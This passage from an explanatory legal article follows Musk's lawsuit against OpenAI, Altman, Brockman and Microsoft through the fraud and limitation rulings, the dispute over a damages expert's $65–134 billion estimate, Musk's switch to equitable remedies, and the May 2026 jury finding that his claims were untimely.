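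The constructive fraud claim relied on the same alleged trust, so the judge let it go forward too.

### The emails of September 2017 and Brockman's notes

The fraud claim centred on a quarrel in the autumn of 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company. On 20 September, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay", and that otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Shivon Zilis that he would also like to continue with the non-profit structure.

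Brockman also kept private notes, which Musk calls a diary. That September he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after talking with Sutskever, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp" (a for-profit benefit corporation). He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. A few days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

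OpenAI argued that Altman's enthusiasm and Brockman's preference were only expressions of feeling, and that Musk had given most of his money before he heard them. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. Under California law a promise implies an intention to keep it, so someone who promises without that intention has misrepresented a fact. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive Musk. In her view, the timing of Musk's donations affected how much he could recover and whether he had sued in time, but did not defeat the claim.

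Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances". The judge was more cautious. The November entry can be read as an admission that the September assurances were false, or as Brockman's reluctance to give a new one that he might not keep. It also came some weeks later, so it can't directly prove what he intended in September. Brockman's later conduct is more damaging for OpenAI, because as late as January 2018 he was telling Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit".

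Musk also had to show that he had relied on the assurances, and his own testimony made this difficult. He said that in 2017 he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled", and a person who does not believe a statement cannot rely on it. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million that August, before the emails. But Musk also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would continue as an open-source nonprofit. He kept paying for its offices until September 2020, giving just under $10 million after he left the board. The judge held that suspicion was not the same as knowing that he could not trust the others, and left the question to the jury. The jury never had to answer it, because she let Musk drop both fraud claims on 24 April 2026, as Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported.

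### Unjust enrichment and the deadline for suing

OpenAI made three arguments against the unjust enrichment claim. First, it said that Musk could not seek restitution while also suing for fraud over the same conduct. The judge found that the claims relied on different facts, since the unjust enrichment claim rested on an implied agreement and the fraud claim on false statements. Second, OpenAI argued that Musk had never expected payment for his gifts. She answered that this requirement applies to people who provide services, whereas Musk had given money. Third, OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late, as it also did against the fraud claims.

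OpenAI had already argued in its motion to dismiss that Altman told Musk about the first for-profit company in 2019, and that this started the three-year limitation period for fraud. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers replied that Altman's email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged promises. She also said she could not decide the question on the allegations alone, but by January 2026 she had the evidence.

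Musk sued in August 2024. His fraud claim had a three-year limit, so it was late if he had discovered the wrong, or should have, before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, which made the cutoff August 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled" |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit company; Musk does not reply |
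| March 2019 | Altman sends a draft announcement, then OpenAI launches the company; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| August 2021 | Cut-off for fraud |
| August 2022 | Cut-off for unjust enrichment |
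| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest a further $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues |

Only the 2023 deal falls after the cut-offs, and Musk said he discovered the wrong then. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him too little as it did. In March 2019, for example, Altman wrote to him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman told him what the limit on their profits was, or that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its assets into the company. Gonzalez Rogers held that these competing accounts created a genuine dispute. She noted that a defendant who wants a ruling on this question before trial has an "extremely difficult burden".

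Gonzalez Rogers's treatment of 2017 is the least convincing part of this analysis. She rejected that date by referring back to her discussion of reliance, where she had asked whether Musk knew that he could not trust the others. But under a California decision that OpenAI cited, the clock starts earlier, once a plaintiff learns facts that "should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation", and Musk had testified that he was suspicious. His best answer is that the founders' reassurances gave him reason to stop worrying, and a jury could have accepted it. Gonzalez Rogers also did not weigh his September 2020 post when she discussed the deadline, and mentioned it only as background on Microsoft. The post is hard to reconcile with a discovery in 2023, and the jury later decided against Musk on timing.

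### What Microsoft knew

Microsoft faced three claims. The interference claim failed because Musk had dropped the contract it depended on. The unjust enrichment claim failed because Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly and had no quasi-contractual relationship with it. His lawyers conceded that this claim used the same evidence as the aiding-and-abetting claim and sought the same relief. That overlap limited the benefit to Microsoft, since a plaintiff who proves aiding and abetting can still ask for disgorgement, which takes away a wrongdoer's gain.

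The aiding-and-abetting claim depended on what Microsoft knew. Under California law, a plaintiff can use circumstantial evidence to show that a defendant must have known of the breach, but a suspicion that "something fishy was going on" is not enough. Microsoft said that no witness had testified to hearing about any duty to Musk. OpenAI had also promised in its investment agreements that the deals would not breach its obligations to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers held that this contradicted Musk's evidence but did not negate it.

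Some of Musk's evidence was striking. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives record a wish not "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). According to the notes, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk".

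The judge found this enough for a trial. None of it shows that anyone at Microsoft believed OpenAI owed Musk a legal duty, and Scott's email alone suggests suspicion more than knowledge. But he wrote it more than a year before Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, and the company invested almost $13 billion more between 2021 and 2024. A jury could infer that executives who repeatedly mentioned the donors and the nonprofit understood the problem. The restructuring papers are more direct evidence, but only of what Microsoft knew from 2022 onwards.

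The October 2020 notes could also help the defence. Microsoft's executives were discussing Musk's objections within weeks of his public complaint, about ten months before the cut-off for fraud claims. If those objections were clear enough to put Microsoft on notice of a breach, it is hard to see why Musk needed until 2023 to discover one.

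## The damages estimate, the jury's role and the verdict

On 16 January 2026, the day after the judge sent the case to trial, Musk filed a notice of the remedies he wanted. He asked for $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) put the total at $79 billion to $134 billion. The figures came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist Musk had hired as an expert witness. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) pointed out that Musk's notice gave no figure for Altman or Brockman. Musk also asked for punitive damages and an injunction, without giving details.

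### How Wazzan reached the figures

Wazzan started with the value of OpenAI's for-profit business, which iAfrica reported as $500 billion. He multiplied it by the nonprofit's share of the business, because Musk's gifts had gone to the nonprofit, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, 50 to 75 per cent.

The low figure of $65.5 billion is easy to reproduce. *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6*, which OpenAI and Microsoft filed together in February 2026, mentions a share of 26.2 per cent in its discussion of Microsoft. If that was the nonprofit's share, its interest was worth $131 billion, and half of that is the low figure. The table works backwards from Wazzan's results.

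| | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed from OpenAI | $65.5 billion | $109.4 billion |
| Part credited to Musk | 50% | 75% |
| Implied value of the nonprofit's interest | $131 billion | $146 billion |
| The same, as a share of $500 billion | 26.2% | 29.2% |
| Claimed from Microsoft | $13.3 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Implied gain to Microsoft, if Wazzan used 26.2% throughout | $102 billion | $128 billion |

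Three quarters of $131 billion is about $98 billion, roughly $11 billion less than the high figure of $109.4 billion. Wazzan may have reached the higher figure by valuing the company at about $557 billion, putting the nonprofit's stake at about 29 per cent, or counting another asset. Neither the defendants' brief nor the judge's ruling explains the difference.

For Microsoft, Wazzan applied the same two percentages to the company's gain on its investment. He seems to have reasoned that part of Microsoft's stake should return to the nonprofit, where Musk could claim his portion. PYMNTS put that stake at 27 per cent, which would be worth $135 billion at a $500 billion valuation. The implied gains in the table are lower, so he probably deducted something, perhaps the money Microsoft had invested.

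The estimate depends heavily on the valuation date. By the May verdict, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Applying the same percentages to that valuation would have raised the claim against OpenAI to between $112 billion and $167 billion, although Musk had given nothing more.

### Why the claim was so much larger than the gift

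Musk gave about $38 million, and even the low figure for OpenAI is more than 1,700 times that. The figure is so much larger because he asked for disgorgement of the defendants' gains rather than repayment of his gift. Suppose a trustee steals $1,000 from a trust and buys shares that rise to $1 million. Repaying only the $1,000 would leave the trustee with a $999,000 profit, which disgorgement would also take.

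The remedy is usually limited to the net profit "attributable to the underlying wrong", a measure from the Restatement of Restitution, rather than every profit the wrongdoer made, so Wazzan needed a percentage for Musk's contribution. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI’s attempt to exclude Musk’s damages expert Dr. Wazzan* described it as 50 to 75 per cent of the value of OpenAI, but the percentage applied only to the nonprofit's interest. Musk's claim against OpenAI therefore came to between 13 and 22 per cent of a $500 billion company.

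iAfrica reported that Musk's lawyers also compared him to an early investor in a start-up, who would expect a return far above the original stake. That comparison is weaker than the disgorgement argument because an early investor gets shares in exchange for the risk, whereas Musk made a charitable gift. The defendants accused him of inventing an "imaginary interest" and trying to raid the nonprofit's assets to cash it out.

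### The dispute over Musk's 50 to 75 per cent

OpenAI and Microsoft filed a Daubert motion, a request to exclude an expert's testimony because the method is unreliable. They mainly challenged the percentage credited to Musk, which Wazzan had based on four factors. Musk's lawyers defended each factor.

| Factor | Defendants' objection | Answer from Musk's side |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's share of donations before he left in 2018 | Wazzan cited no evidence that early money was worth more | Early gifts were seed funding, which mattered more to OpenAI's success |
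| A draft table from 2017 showing who would own a proposed company | The founders never agreed on it, and it assumed that Musk would invest $100 million | Brockman and Sutskever proposed it, so it showed how they valued him |
| Musk's stake in xAI | It was the largest of his stakes in five companies, and Wazzan ignored the smaller ones | An AI start-up is a closer comparison than a car company such as Tesla |
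| Non-monetary contributions, such as recruiting | Wazzan never put a value on them, for Musk or anyone else | The defendants' experts had no method for valuing them either |

The objection to the 2017 table is particularly strong because the percentages in it reflected money the founders were expected to invest later, and Musk never made the investment. His lawyers replied that the table assumed investments by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever too. The defendants answered that this proved their point, because those three would have received smaller stakes for investing less.

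More fundamentally, Wazzan could not explain how the four factors produced his range. When a lawyer asked at his deposition what portion of the range came from Musk's donations, he replied, "All of it." The lawyer asked whether the non-monetary contributions therefore accounted for none of it. "All of it is attributed to all of it," Wazzan said. "I haven't parsed it out." Musk's lawyers called the factors "mutually reinforcing", but a juror cannot work out from that how much weight to give any of them.

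Wazzan had written that it was "necessary" to compare Musk's contributions with other people's, but he had not calculated a share for Altman, Brockman or Sutskever, and said the others "would reside in the piece that's left over". He credited Musk with recruiting Durk Kingma, one of OpenAI's early researchers, but admitted that he did not know who Kingma was. Musk's side replied that the analysis of donations was inherently comparative, which was true of the money but did not answer the criticism about his nonfinancial contributions.

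The defendants also argued that Wazzan had assumed every gain made after the for-profit company was created was wrongful, without linking any of them to a particular act. They said he had counted Microsoft's liability twice, because his three steps were supposed to measure all the wrongful gains attributable to Musk, and he then added more for Microsoft.

### Why the judge let the testimony in

Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 13 March and denied the motion twelve days later in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She did not endorse the estimate, writing that the issue was "not whether the Court agrees with Dr. Wazzan" but whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts. She found that he had adequately explained each factor and drawn on financial literature and his own experience with start-ups. She excused the lack of an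 accepted method because she considered the facts of the case unusual and Silicon Valley start-ups difficult to value. She left the complaint about "cherry-picked" factors for jurors to weigh.

She also held that a damages expert may assume the defendant is liable and leave causation to other witnesses. If jurors found that only some of Musk's claims succeeded, or that only some of his gifts had produced wrongful profits, they could accept part of Wazzan's testimony and reject the rest. Wazzan had not separated the contributions from one another, which makes this harder.

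The ruling was generous to Musk in other ways. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss a 2022 decision, cited by the defendants, in which she had excluded an economist in a case against Apple for picking out "a few data points". The defendants had also cited *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that there is no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony, but she cited that case only for a different point. She also wrote that the record disproved the claim that Wazzan had failed to compare Musk with others, which is hard to reconcile with his deposition.

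The judge's reasoning on Microsoft is more persuasive. Microsoft argued that it could be made to give up only gains caused by its own misconduct. She replied that someone who aids and abets a wrong is liable for the wrong itself, and relied on a 2014 California appellate decision, *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners*. The defendants there had bought stock in a company whose founders had breached their duties to the plaintiff, and the court held that the defendants could have to give up their profits on the stock. The jury would decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had contributed to the harm. She put off the question of double counting until after the trial, adding that Musk "cannot double recover".

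*Pretrial Order No. 2* also limited what witnesses could tell the jury. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated the 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but they could not say that neither attorney general had objected. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, could testify about AI's power and risks, but he could not give his opinion on potential catastrophe, in which he cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction.

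Gonzalez Rogers excluded some social media posts that a former OpenAI executive had written in May 2024. The posts bore directly on the deadline for suing, because Musk wanted to use them to show that he had no earlier reason to discover OpenAI's change into a business. She pointed out that Musk had already said he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had made this change, and hired lawyers that year to investigate.

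### Musk gives up the money

Two weeks after winning the right to present Wazzan's estimate, Musk abandoned the request it was meant to support. On 7 April, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, announced that he would not seek any remedy for his own benefit. If he won, he would ask the judge for five orders:

- an injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research, with the court supervising future products and deals that affected them;
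- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit;
- the return to the charity of the equity and other personal benefits Altman and Brockman had obtained;
- the return to the charity of all other improper gains, including Microsoft's;
- the reversal of the for-profit conversion, which he called the most fundamental of the five.

In January, Musk had wanted the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him, but after the change he wanted others to pay the nonprofit. Wazzan had testified that "all of it", meaning all the OpenAI gains he had calculated, belonged to the nonprofit, and that he had not analysed the profits of any other OpenAI defendant. He therefore had no figure for what Altman or Brockman owed the nonprofit.

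OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush" in its response on 10 April. It objected that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said he had no standing to do. It added that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director. OpenAI also noted that Musk had not tried to stop the restructuring when he learned of it in September 2025. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings and "not this transaction itself".

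The history mostly supported OpenAI. At the hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers asked whether Musk sought an identical remedy on all four claims, and his lawyer said, "Correct, Your Honor." When she added that Musk was therefore not seeking any other kind of remedy, the lawyer did not disagree. The lawyer also said Musk's side would not go into much detail about the 2025 restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers made her evidence rulings, including the one on the attorneys general, after hearing those answers. But OpenAI exaggerated when it said the January notice identified only one remedy, because the notice also reserved the right to ask for an injunction. OpenAI dismissed that passage as "boilerplate".

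The new request also made more sense as a remedy for breach of a charitable trust. A donor who says a charity has misused his gift would normally want the money returned to its proper use. Musk's January request would have taken at least $65 billion from the charity he said he was protecting. In the April notice, he cited a California statute under which a plaintiff with standing can sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" such a breach. The statute gave him an answer to the standing objection but did not excuse the late change.

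On 24 April, three days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims of fraud and constructive fraud at Musk's request. Musk no longer wanted money for himself, and the usual remedy for fraud compensates the person who was deceived. Dropping the claims also meant he did not have to prove that he had relied on promises he already doubted. OpenAI, Altman and Brockman still faced claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft still faced the claim that it had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

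### What the jury had to decide

In January, Musk assumed that jurors would set the amount of disgorgement. His lawyers argued that it was a "legal" remedy, like ordinary damages, rather than an "equitable" one, like an injunction. The distinction matters because the Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases only for legal claims. The April notice made much of this argument irrelevant, because Musk described everything he wanted as equitable relief that the judge would grant after a verdict.

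The judge divided the trial into liability and remedies stages on the same basis. The jury in the first stage was advisory, so its verdict would guide her but not bind her. Federal judges can use an advisory jury when the parties have no right to a binding one, but they must then make their own decision.

Punitive damages had become doubtful by then. In January, Musk had planned to seek them if he won on the claims of intentional wrongdoing, but they were not among the five remedies in April. Fraud is one of the main grounds for punitive damages in California, and he had dropped both fraud claims.

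### The verdict of 18 May 2026

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Each claim had its own cut-off date, and the three dates the American Bazaar listed by count match the time limits.

| Claim | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
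| Unjust enrichment | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

The date for Microsoft is later than the first because Musk did not add the company to the case until November 2024.

Musk testified that he had come to realise what was happening in three "phases", the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) argued that this account was too convenient, because old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested that he had felt betrayed years earlier. In September 2020, before all three cut-off dates, he publicly complained that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the Daily Journal that all the evidence except Musk's own testimony supported the defendants.

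The jury also found that Musk had brought his claim against Microsoft too late, even though his case against it centred on its $10 billion investment in 2023, well after the cut-off. The jurors gave no reasons, but they may have concluded that Musk had enough information about the alleged breach by November 2021 and that the 2023 investment did not restart the limitations period.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot". This is consistent with her refusal to decide the question before trial, because she could now weigh Musk's testimony against the rest of the evidence. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline and did not reach those about the alleged trust.

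Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk knew or should have known about the alleged wrong is largely factual. His better chance would be to argue that the judge applied the wrong legal rule about when the time limit for suing begins.

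The verdict did not resolve the phase-two claims, including the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims.
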